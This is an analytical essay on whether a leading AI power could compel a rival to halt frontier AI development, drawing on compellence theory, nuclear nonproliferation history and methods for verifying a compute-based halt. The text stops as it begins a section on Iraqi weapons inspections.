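# Demanding that a rival state halt frontier AI development: compellence, its record and its limits

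## What it means to demand that a rival stop

Compellence is the use of a threat to make another state do something, or stop something it is already doing. The term comes from Cold War strategy, where it usually concerned missiles, blockades and armies. A state that leads in AI (the leader) might try to use its lead to make the state behind it (the rival) halt frontier AI development, meaning the training and improvement of the most capable general-purpose systems. No government is publicly known to have issued such an ultimatum, and neither Washington nor Beijing has reported one from their exchanges of 2025 and 2026. Any judgement about how the demand would fare must therefore rely on theory and on past demands about other technologies.

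### Deterrence, compellence and coercive diplomacy

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) distinguished between threats meant to keep an adversary from starting something and threats meant to make him act or stop what he is doing. He illustrated the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road has made his threat and can wait, because whoever comes along decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has a much more complicated task, because he has to arrange matters so that he will collide unless the other moves.

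In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called the second kind of threat compellence. A state trying to deter makes its threat and waits, while a state trying to compel has to move first and often has to keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. This is one reason Schelling thought compellence was harder. NATO's threat to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, was deterrence. President Kennedy's demand in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove the nuclear missiles it had already sent to Cuba was compellence, and was needed only because an earlier American warning against installing them had failed.

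A demand about AI can look like deterrence or compellence. "Do not build a superintelligent system" (one far more capable than any human), addressed to a state that has not built one, sounds like deterrence. But the rival's laboratories are already doing the work that might lead to such a system, and Schelling observed that a threat against continuing an activity has much of the character of compellence, because someone has to set a deadline and the pressure may have to start before the other side believes the threat. A demand to stop current training at least refers to something that exists, whereas a purely deterrent threat concerns a future system. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a state can hardly convey a clear threat against a future system if it cannot describe the system's characteristics or reliably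 detect its approach. And if everyone believes the system would bring an enormous advantage, there may be no penalty large enough to dissuade a state from building it.

The political scientist Alexander George preferred a third term, "coercive diplomacy". In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), George and Simons reserve it for defensive demands, made to persuade an opponent to stop or undo an encroachment. The strategy relies mainly on threats but leaves room for persuasion and concessions. Any force is small, just enough to show that more could follow. Cuba is again the nuclear example. Kennedy first demonstrated his resolve with a naval quarantine, and turned to concessions only towards the end. George uses "blackmail" for threats that make a victim surrender something of value without a fight.

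A leader demanding that a rival halt AI development would say that the rival's programme endangers it. The rival, which has invaded nobody and is doing what the leader does, would call the demand blackmail. The difference matters because George and Simons found that recognised legitimacy helps the coercing side win support at home and abroad and denies the target outside backing. A leader that kept training its own systems would have trouble claiming that legitimacy. George and Simons also found that larger demands stiffen resistance. Asking the rival to stop is a smaller demand than asking it to destroy the models it has already trained, which would be a demand to undo, like the removal of the missiles from Cuba.

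A state can back its demand with a threat of punishment or of denial, terms that go back to a 1959 study by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Punishment inflicts pain until the target yields. A nuclear example would be destroying one city for each day that an army stays in place. Denial makes the target's effort fail whatever the target decides, as with a threat to bomb a reactor before it can make material for a weapon.

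Denial shades into plain force, which differs from coercion in what it can achieve. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, treats coercion as a bargain in which the target must be better off complying than suffering the penalty. A leader that destroyed the rival's data centres would not be bargaining, and would get only what destruction can get. A threat can sometimes get more because, as Schelling noted, it can induce an enemy government to use its own authority on the coercer's behalf. A lasting halt would need this, because somebody has to order the rival's engineers not to start again.

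### The four parts of a demand

George and Simons give a full ultimatum three components: a specific demand, a time limit and a threat of punishment for refusal. Schelling supplies a fourth, the assurance that compliance will end the pressure. Any compellent demand can be broken down into these four components.

The demanded act must be one that the target can perform and both sides can recognise. "Stop where you are" is simpler than "go back", which leaves open how far. In the Cuban missile crisis, it was clear what Washington wanted and that Moscow could do it, and fairly clear how long it would take and how others might check. The American bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 had a vaguer purpose, to reduce the North's support for the guerrillas in the South. Schelling suspected that Washington was demanding a result without specifying how Hanoi should achieve it, because Washington did not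 know which kinds of help mattered most or how much control Hanoi had over the guerrillas. Whether a state has complied with that sort of demand is nearly always open to argument.

A deadline is necessary because the target could otherwise put off complying indefinitely. The deadline must allow enough time to comply, but not so much that the target has no need to. It must also come before the threatened action. Threatening to bomb Cuba on Thursday unless the missiles were gone by the following month would have been useless.

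The threat has to be strong and believed, and the side making it must be able to accept the risk of carrying it out. Schelling used a small model to work out how large a threat should be, and the model can be restated for this case. Suppose the rival gains 1 by continuing rather than complying, and loses X if the leader carries out the threat. The leader gains 1 from a halt and loses Y if it carries out the threat. The leader commits itself to carry out the threat with probability q if the rival continues. The rival does better to comply when (1 − q) − qX < 0, or q > 1/(1 + X). But the threat may still fail, with probability P, for reasons the leader cannot affect, for instance because it misjudged what the rival wants. The leader's expected gain is then 1 − P − PqY, which is positive only when q < (1 − P)/(PY).

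The gap can be narrow. In an invented example where X is 9, Y is 5 and the chance of failure is even, the leader needs to threaten at least a 10 per cent chance of punishment, but threatening more than 20 per cent is worse than making no threat. If the chance of failure rises to 70 per cent, the upper limit drops to about 8.6 per cent, which is below the minimum, so no threat is worth making. The model leaves out reputation and repeated play, but it explains why Schelling favoured threats of a limited risk over threats of certain disaster, and why not knowing its rival's motives harms a leader so much.

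Governments most easily forget the assurance that a target will be safe if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that he will be safe standing still. In compellence this is hard to demonstrate beforehand, because a target told to move back a mile has to trust that nobody will then ask for a second mile. Positive inducements often accompany the assurance, but Jakobsen (2007) treats them as a separate requirement, alongside a credible threat of force, a deadline and assurances against future demands. Jakobsen predicts that coercive diplomacy will fail against highly committed targets, including states seeking weapons of mass destruction, if any of these is missing.

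Real demands are often incomplete. A government may make one threat or take one step, then wait for an answer before trying another, which George and Simons call the try-and-see approach. Or it may announce that it will gradually increase pressure without setting a deadline, which they call a gradual turning of the screw.

### An AI ultimatum written out

Put into the four parts, a demand from the leader might run as follows. It is hypothetical in every detail.

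1. The act: the rival stops every training run above a stated amount of computing, starts no new ones, and admits inspectors to its largest data centres.
2. The deadline: ninety days.
3. The threat: if the rival has not stopped by then, the leader and its allies will end all sales to it of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and remote computing, and will afterwards use cyberattacks to disable the data centres where the training takes place.
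4. The assurance: if the rival stops, the leader will carry out none of this, will ease its existing restrictions on chips for other uses, will give the rival access to the services of its own AI systems, and will make no further demands.

The demand is for a one-sided halt, because the leader does not commit to stopping anything itself. In a mutual halt, both sides would stop, at once or in agreed steps. The threat combines punishment with denial, because losing chips would hurt much of the rival's economy and no AI can be trained in a disabled data centre.

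A chip embargo also has what Schelling calls connectedness, a link between the pressure and the demand. When the leader withholds chips over AI training, the rival can see what the dispute is about and roughly where it ends. A tariff on the rival's steel would not make this clear. But the embargo falls well short of Schelling's ideal, an action that the initiator cannot call off and that stops automatically when the rival complies. The leader could resume chip sales at any time without getting a halt, so the rival may hope to wait out the embargo. The leader could also keep the embargo in place after a halt, so the rival has reason to doubt the fourth clause.

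George and Simons identify four ways an ultimatum can go wrong, based on earlier cases. The target may think it is a bluff. It may refuse because yielding would be humiliating or politically ruinous. It may believe the threat and attack first, as Japan did in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. Or it may comply in part, hoping the coercing side will settle for less. In the case of AI, the rival might suspend its largest training runs but continue smaller ones.

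### Why a leader might consider one

Only a very large prize could justify such risks, and some writers think frontier AI offers one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The proposed mechanism is that AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which then help even more, so a modest early lead could grow until nobody can close it.

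Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, survey views on the military effects of such a lead. Some analysts worry that it could let a state neutralise an adversary's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart these schemes even if a superintelligence were behind them, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. Present evidence cannot settle the dispute, but a government could act without being sure who is right, simply because it fears that its rival might gain such a lead first.

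The leading state could want its rival to stop for either of two reasons, and they support different demands. One is to keep its advantage, and a halt serves that purpose because the leader carries on while the rival stops. This motive already appears in American politics. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks).

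The other reason is to prevent anyone from building a system that its makers cannot control. Rendall and colleagues see this as a new danger in an AI race, in addition to the older dangers of being overtaken and of war, and they expect a race to make it worse by encouraging both sides to skimp on safety. But if the worry is loss of control, the leader's own laboratories are also a danger, and probably the more immediate one, because they are ahead. A leader worried only about this would have no good reason to exempt itself. Most governments would presumably have both motives, and if a state lectures its rival about safety while continuing to train its own systems, the rival is likely to conclude that the first reason is the real one.

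### Nuclear history as a stand-in

General studies of coercion offer few close parallels. George and Simons examined seven American attempts and counted two clear successes (Laos in 1961–62 and Cuba), three clear failures and two ambiguous results. None of the seven centred on a demand that another state stop developing a technology. Nuclear history has several cases that did, or nearly did. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, considered force against China's programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and later spent decades pressing Iran and North Korea. Writers on AI turn to these cases because in each one a government feared what a rival could do with the technology and had to think about what to threaten and what to offer.

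The analogy with a nuclear weapons programme is weakest in two places. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow product, and private companies rather than the state do most of the leading work. Lonergan, borrowing a comparison from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, describes AI as closer to electricity than to the bomb. A rival that halted would therefore give up civilian growth as well as military power. The state making the demand would also be unsure, as Washington was about Hanoi, how far the threatened government controls the people whose behaviour has to change.

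The second weakness is that the most likely rival already has nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, China, Iran and North Korea had none when American efforts to restrain their nuclear programmes began. The United States and China, which lead AI development, both have them. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add, however, that the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba, and that clear signs of runaway AI progress on the other side might lead a government to take such a risk again. Jakobsen requires a credible threat to defeat the target, or deny it its objectives, quickly and with little loss, and this condition is very hard to meet by military means against a nuclear power.

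## Why stopping a program is harder than not starting one

Political scientists widely accept Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but they explain it in different ways. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists several of these explanations before presenting evidence on how such threats turn out. None of the scholars it lists was writing about AI, so judging which explanations would hold for a national AI programme takes some inference.

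### Why a target resists

Schelling thought that having to move first also makes the coercer's threat harder to believe. The coercer keeps the last chance to avoid a fight, so the target may expect it to back down. The same problem arises with AI, where the rival's engineers defy the demand just by continuing to work, and the coercer has to pick a date after which it will no longer tolerate that. Nuclear programmes offered some natural dates, such as the loading of a reactor or a first test. AI training offers fewer, because one week looks much like the next. Theorists insist that compellence needs a deadline, but Sechser finds that real compellent threats rarely state one, because leaders prefer to keep their options open.

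Robert Art attributes the difficulty to humiliation. A government that never starts a programme can say it never wanted one, but a government that closes one after an ultimatum has visibly given in. For AI, I expect the humiliation to depend on how public the demand is. Idle data centres are less visible than ships carrying missiles home from Cuba, and if the leading state asked privately, its rival could present a halt as its own safety measure. In the Cuban crisis, the United States made its most explicit threat privately, in a meeting between Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador. But a leading state that has promised its own public a tough line may not want to keep its demand private.

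Other scholars draw on loss aversion. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Giving up an existing program would therefore weigh more on a state than forgoing the possible gain from a new one, because the state already counts the existing program as its own.

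An adaptation of Schelling's model of threats shows how much this might matter. The rival still gains 1 from the programme and faces a punishment X with probability q, but losses now weigh λ times as much as gains. A rival that has not started does better to abstain when (1 − q) − λqX < 0, or q > 1/(1 + λX). A rival with a running programme already counts the 1 as its own, so complying means a certain loss of 1, while defying means a chance q of losing 1 + X. Since both outcomes are losses, λ cancels out, and the rival complies only when q > 1/(1 + X). If X is 9 and losses weigh double, a 5.3 per cent chance of punishment is enough to prevent a start, but stopping a running programme takes 10 per cent. The real gap may be wider, because prospect theory also predicts that people will gamble to avoid a certain loss. But the theory came from experiments on individuals, and a cabinet may behave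 differently.

It is unclear how much a halt in AI development would feel like a loss. The rival would keep the models it had already trained and give up systems it had not yet built, which looks more like a missed gain. But a government that has planned its economy and armed forces around continued progress may already treat that progress as its own. If it halted alone, its relative position would also worsen every month.

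Sechser's list leaves out the people who depend on a programme. A running programme has a budget, a staff and officials who have staked their careers on it, so it has more defenders than one that exists only on paper. Nuclear programmes become harder to redirect as they mature, partly for this reason. Of these explanations, I think this one applies best to AI. The rival's government would have to overrule private companies, their investors and the many businesses that use their products. But some of those companies might lobby for compliance if the threat was to cut off foreign chips or customers they relied on.

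Barry Posen's explanation is that yielding invites further demands. It concerns the assurance that comes with a threat, and it would apply to AI as much as to territory.

### What happened to 210 threats

Sechser built his dataset to test claims of this kind. It contains 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another materially change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. The threat could be verbal or could consist of public military manoeuvres accompanying the demand. Sechser leaves out threats against rebels and other non-state groups, threats between states already at war, and demands that a target accept something the challenger has already seized. He includes probable bluffs because a bluff that is obvious in hindsight may not have been obvious at the time.

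The requirement of a material change excludes some cases that other scholars call compellence. In 1950 the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Sechser does not count the warning because US troops had not yet crossed, although Washington had already approved the crossing. By the same rule, a demand to stop current training runs could count, but a demand never to begin a larger one would not. The dataset would also exclude an ultimatum backed only by a chip embargo, because it threatens no military force.

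Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser also compares the rates for different kinds of challenger.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 87 (41.4%) |
| Challenger outspends target on its military | 163 | 59 (36.2%) |
| Challenger does not outspend target | 47 | 28 (59.6%) |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons and target has none | 33 | 6 (18.2%) |
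| All other pairings | 177 | 81 (45.8%) |
| Challenger mobilises or displays force | 162 | 81 (50.0%) |
| Challenger does neither | 48 | 6 (12.5%) |

Surprisingly, stronger challengers did worse. Sechser suspects that targets fear what a powerful state will demand next, though he notes that his comparisons do not control for other factors. The same caution applies to the apparent benefit of showing force. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis (Glick-Unterman 2020), catalogues every compellent mobilisation and verbal threat by an American president since 1970. Beyond some point, costlier signals went with a lower chance that the target would give in. One possible reason, suggested by the run-up to the two Iraq wars, is that presidents send the costliest signals late, when compellence is already likely to fail and they are preparing for war or trying to justify it.

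In my view, we can learn little about an AI ultimatum from the 41 per cent figure. Nearly 59 per cent of the episodes involved territory, whereas a demand to halt AI development would be a demand for a policy change. Policy demands appear in 47 per cent of episodes (many episodes involved more than one kind of demand) and cover matters as varied as import tariffs and the admission of weapons inspectors. Only 20 of the 242 pairings of challenger and target were between two major powers.

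The figure alone also doesn't show that compellence is harder than deterrence, since that would require comparing it with a success rate for deterrence. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, write that empirical studies have found compellence harder, and they cite Sechser's figure and a 1984 study of deterrence by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett for the relative rates. But different scholars compiled the two lists of cases by different rules, so the comparison is loose.

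Some evidence also suggests that compellence has become harder over time. Dziubinski's doctoral dissertation, *Compellence* (2004), finds that the success rate dropped quickly after the Second World War and stayed low, while states kept attempting compellence at the historic rate. His suggested causes include the American policy of containment and the spread of norms against compellence. I would not rely heavily on this trend, because Dziubinski drew his cases from a general database of militarised disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) report in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, that barely a tenth of the disputes in that database contain a threat.

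### Whether nuclear weapons help

Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so it matters whether these weapons make compellence easier. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) argues that they are uniquely poor tools for compellence, finding that nuclear states were no more likely than others to make successful compellent threats.

*Standoffs* returns to the question with a stricter definition of success, under which the target must meet every demand and the challenger must not have used force. Nuclear challengers succeeded in 20 per cent of cases and non-nuclear challengers in 32 per cent. After controlling for the stakes, the conventional military balance and other factors, the estimated chance of success is 29 per cent for a nuclear challenger and 41 per cent for a non-nuclear one. The difference is not statistically significant, so while the evidence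 supports the claim that nuclear weapons do not help, it does not show that they reduce a challenger's chances.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it, that using one would bring an enormous backlash, and that a coercer's own survival is seldom at stake. In a dispute over AI, the coercer would not need to capture anything, but it would still face the backlash and struggle to convince anyone that it would use nuclear weapons over another country's training runs. A leading state that sincerely believed its survival was at stake would be more credible than the typical coercer they describe.

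Matthew Kroenig used a different dataset and found instead that the state with the larger arsenal tends to prevail in crises between nuclear powers, a finding he defended on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. But a state can prevail in a crisis without compelling anyone. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 per cent of the observations in Kroenig's source, the International Crisis Behavior dataset, contain no coercive threat. The dataset counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though Moscow merely denounced the rescue. Sechser's cases are therefore better evidence about ultimatums.

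Downes and Glaser think both camps have mostly counted the wrong cases, because a threat by a nuclear-armed state is not necessarily a nuclear threat, and in most crises the weapons did not affect the result. They count only demands that came with an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use, and find ten threats in nine cases since 1945, two of which barely qualify. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. That is a success rate of 30 per cent, but judging one outcome differently would change it by ten points.

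In one account, a nuclear threat can work in two ways. Usually it arises from a crisis that has been escalating for some time. States that care little have dropped out by then, so the two that remain are fairly evenly matched in commitment and capability, and their arsenals do not predict who will yield. The outcome depends on what each side reveals during the crisis about how much it cares. Occasionally the threat comes as a shock. Japan had not considered an atomic bomb when it chose to fight, so the bomb changed its calculation, and a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage mattered.

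In an AI ultimatum between today's nuclear powers, each side would almost certainly know about the other's arsenal. If Downes and Glaser are right, the outcome would depend largely on whether the leading state could convince its rival of how much it wanted a halt. They also reject the idea that having more warheads helps when both sides have large forces that can survive an attack. The leading state might still surprise its rival with a capability that its AI systems had provided. Downes and Glaser's account suggests that this could help, but their evidence concerns nuclear weapons and does not test it.

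### Sanctions on programmes already running

Most of the threats Sechser studied did not concern weapons programmes. *Standoffs* lists roughly forty failed threats by nuclear challengers, and the closest to a demand about a weapons programme is the American and British demand in 1998 that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors. The political scientist Nicholas Miller has studied a much closer parallel, American sanctions against states that sought nuclear weapons.

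Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt programmes already under way. The change dates from then because Congress passed laws committing the United States to sanction states that took certain steps towards a bomb. This fits Schelling's account of deterrence, in which one side commits itself first and leaves the next move to the other. A government considering a programme could see the penalty in advance and knew that a president would have trouble waiving it.

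The threat worked on states with a lot to lose. Miller measures vulnerability by how much a state depends on the United States for its economy and security, including through trade, aid and the presence of American troops. His test on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 supports the argument. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile written when he had just finished his doctorate, reports that nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

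Sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes that are already under way. They succeeded in only three of 22 such cases, or about 14 per cent, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review of Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea from 2002.

Two of the exceptions, South Korea and Taiwan, began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s and did not expect sanctions. The other two, Iraq and, at least temporarily, Iran, backed down because the penalties were heavier than they had expected, for instance because many countries joined in. Only three successes were counted, so at least one of these four retreats, perhaps Iran's, does not count as a full success. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes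 from American policy toward Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat can stop a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions.

An AI rival would probably do poorly on the test of dependence. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the friendly states that American policy coerced or persuaded out of their nuclear programmes. The United States could threaten to stop protecting some of these states. It does not protect China, so a leader's leverage over a great-power rival would have to come from trade and technology. It is less clear whether the rival would meet the test of surprise. It started its AI programme long before anyone gave it an ultimatum, much as South Korea and Taiwan started their nuclear programmes before the sanctions laws. But if it has already faced chip restrictions, it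 has had a warning and time to prepare.

The figure of three out of 22 may also understate the effect of sanctions, because it counts only programmes that stopped. Jacob (2023) studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and distinguished between slowing a programme, stopping it and rolling it back. Sanctions sometimes contributed significantly but indirectly to ending programmes, by limiting a state's resources or changing its motives. They can limit resources even if the target never gives in. A chip embargo might likewise slow the rival's AI development without stopping it, and a leader that mainly wanted time might accept that. A leader worried about loss of control would gain less, since a slower programme could still produce a dangerous system.

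### Objections to the comparison

Successful deterrence is hard to observe because the evidence is something that did not happen. A state may have refrained because of a threat, or it may never have wanted a bomb. A researcher who credits the threat whenever nothing happens will overstate deterrence. But Sechser notes that some of the most important deterrent threats work without anyone stating them, and a list of explicit threats will miss those successes.

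The decline in new nuclear weapons programmes that Miller finds has other possible causes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear exports in the mid-1970s. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's variable for the years after 1976 may partly capture the treaty's effect, although Miller finds a similar pattern for dependence on the United States with or without controlling for treaty membership. In the symposium by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe adds that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In Coe's account, each superpower could have let its friends acquire the bomb, but the other would have done the same and both would have lost influence, so they cooperated to stop everyone. If Coe is right, American threats worked partly because the Soviet Union was helping. A state demanding that its main rival halt AI development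 would have no such partner, because the obvious candidate is the rival itself.

I think selection is the most serious objection. Miller's argument implies that the states most vulnerable to sanctions never start, so those with running programmes are mostly the ones that expected punishment and decided to accept it. The 14 per cent success rate therefore measures how sanctions fare against unusually determined governments, and we can't infer from it how much harder it is to stop a given government than to keep the same government from starting. South Korea and Taiwan both had running programmes, and both gave way because their dependence on the United States outweighed whatever budgets, staff and pride they had invested. On this evidence, it may be more useful to ask why a rival began and what punishment it expected than to ask whether it has begun.

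Selection could also distort the figures on military threats if states make them only when the stakes are high and the target is stubborn. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this among nuclear challengers. They treat demands over territory or leadership as high-stakes, and these made up 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands, compared with 72 per cent for non-nuclear states. Many of the nuclear challengers' failed demands were for small concessions, such as releasing the crew of a captured American ship. Nuclear states also had no consistent advantage when Sechser and Fuhrmann analysed high-stakes and low-stakes crises separately, and a model that jointly estimated the chance of making a threat and its chance of success produced similar results. These checks weaken the objection for nuclear weapons in general, but Downes and Glaser reply that they do not settle it for the few cases in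 which a state actually made a nuclear threat.

The two sides may also disagree about who is changing the status quo. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that many of the cases in Huth and Russett's deterrence data could equally be classed as compellence. American threats against China in the 1950s were deterrent if their purpose was to defend Taiwan, but Beijing could see them as an attempt to force it to accept the division of its country. Sechser classified cases by the material facts and ignored each side's view of what was rightful. This makes the coding consistent but does not change how a target sees the demand.

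AI makes the disagreement sharper because the technology keeps advancing. The leading state could say that it only wants to preserve the existing balance, which the rival's next system would upset. The rival could say that the status quo is both countries developing AI, and that the leading state is the one asking for a change. Sechser's rule would favour the rival, at least where the demand is to stop training that is already under way. More importantly, the rival's government will decide whether to comply based on its own idea of the status quo. If that includes continued progress, it will see a halt as a loss, however the leading state describes it.

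## What would count as stopping, and who could check it

A rival that agreed to halt frontier AI development would have to know which activities to end, and the leader would need a way to tell whether the rival had really ended them. Without one, the leader wouldn't know when to carry out its threat.

### Four possible demands

The usual proposal is a limit on computing. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs, and an agreement could forbid any run above a chosen total, much as negotiators capped Iran's uranium enrichment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, four of which name a limit. The lowest, in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times as much.

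A leading state could instead forbid automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human direction. Or it could cap the rival's stock of AI chips, or demand that it close specific data centres.

| Demand | What the rival gives up | What outsiders can see | What takes inspectors | What better algorithms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a compute threshold | Its next generation of large models | Large data centres, but not the work inside them | Checking that declared runs account for all the computing | Make models below the limit more capable |
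| No automated AI research | A possible route to very fast progress | Very little | Reading code and logs, questioning staff | Let fewer chips do the same research |
| A cap on AI chips | Growth in every large-scale use of AI | Chip sales by foreign manufacturers | Counting existing chips and visiting domestic factories | Get more out of the permitted chips |
| Closure of named data centres | Everything those sites do, including civilian services | Whether the sites still draw power and give off heat | Finding out where the chips went | Let smaller, unnamed sites take over |

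Closing a data centre is the easiest kind of halt to confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point. But closure is a blunt demand, since the same building may both train new models and serve hospitals and banks. A ban on automated research would spare those services but would be very hard to check from outside, because a data centre where AI systems do research looks much like one where they handle customer service. Inspectors would have to find out what the AI systems were working on and judge how much of that work people had directed.

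A halt could also be conditional. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, includes among its checkable rules a ban on developing a model further, or deploying it widely, while it poses unmanageable security risks. A violation would leave traces, such as a more capable model with a suspect training history. Somebody would still have to decide which risks are unmanageable, and Baker and colleagues leave that to others. In an ultimatum, the leader and the rival would probably disagree about it from the start.

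Algorithmic progress undermines any fixed limit on computing. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would then take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. To keep that capability out of the rival's reach, the leader would have to keep lowering the limit. The rival would see each reduction as a further demand, which the leader's assurance was supposed to rule out. The leader could announce a schedule of reductions at the start, but nobody knows the rate of progress well enough to write one.

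### What the checks can find

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs: confirming that the rival's declared activities are what it claims, and confirming that it has no undeclared ones. Undeclared activities could use spare computing in known data centres or run in hidden ones. A rival that cheats will choose whichever route the checks cover worst, so even excellent inspection of declared sites is worth little if the rival can hide another site.

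Inspectors could audit known data centres by comparing how much computing the chips could have done in a given period with the jobs that the operator declared. If 20,000 chips ran at full power for three months and the declared jobs would have kept them busy for only two, the operator has to account for the other month of computing. Power meters and other sensors can help to estimate the total. To test whether the declared jobs are genuine, inspectors can rerun parts of them on a small cluster that both sides trust and see whether the results match.

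Security features inside the chips could give a fuller record by logging what each chip does. But the rival might suspect a hidden back door in chips the leader designed, and the leader would have similar doubts about the rival's chips. Devices attached to the cables could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Both sides could examine these devices beforehand, and engineers could fit some versions to existing hardware.

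Nobody has yet built or seriously tested many of these tools. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people, namely protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, would be ready sooner. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A state issuing a 90-day ultimatum in the near future could hardly rely on the more sophisticated methods. It might therefore demand that whole data centres shut down, which it could check, even if a narrower demand would have served its purpose and been easier for the rival to accept.

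Hidden sites are harder still to check. The most promising way to monitor new chips is to track them from the factory, because few firms can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. This helps much less with chips that are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to their owners. They think investigators could identify the owners of many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips.

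Satellites can detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip this literature uses as its unit. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the sort of chillers found on hotels and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

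Power monitoring also fails as sites get smaller. A 10-megawatt load that hardly varies between day and night is unusual, though cryptocurrency mines have one too. A 100-kilowatt load is hard to pick out among those of millions of ordinary businesses. Investigators would also need the rival's electricity records, and a site that generated its own power might not appear in them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts and note that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce power on that scale.

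How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table below gives rough training times, assuming each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak.

| Size of hidden site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

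A leader that set its limit at 10²⁷ could ignore a site with 10,000 chips, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require it to find sites with 1,000 chips, which satellites can't reliably do. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if they weren't deliberately concealed. If the rival was trying to hide its sites, nobody could rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

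These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The 10,000 figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips, which developers might link together over ordinary networks. Chips are also becoming more efficient, with computing per watt improving about 1.6 times a year according to Scher and Thiergart. Combined with the invented rate of algorithmic progress above, this would cut the power needed to train a given model in a given time almost fivefold each year.

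### Iraq and the weapons it no longer had

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons work. Sanctions would stay until it did. The Council sent a new UN commission to check compliance, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear part.

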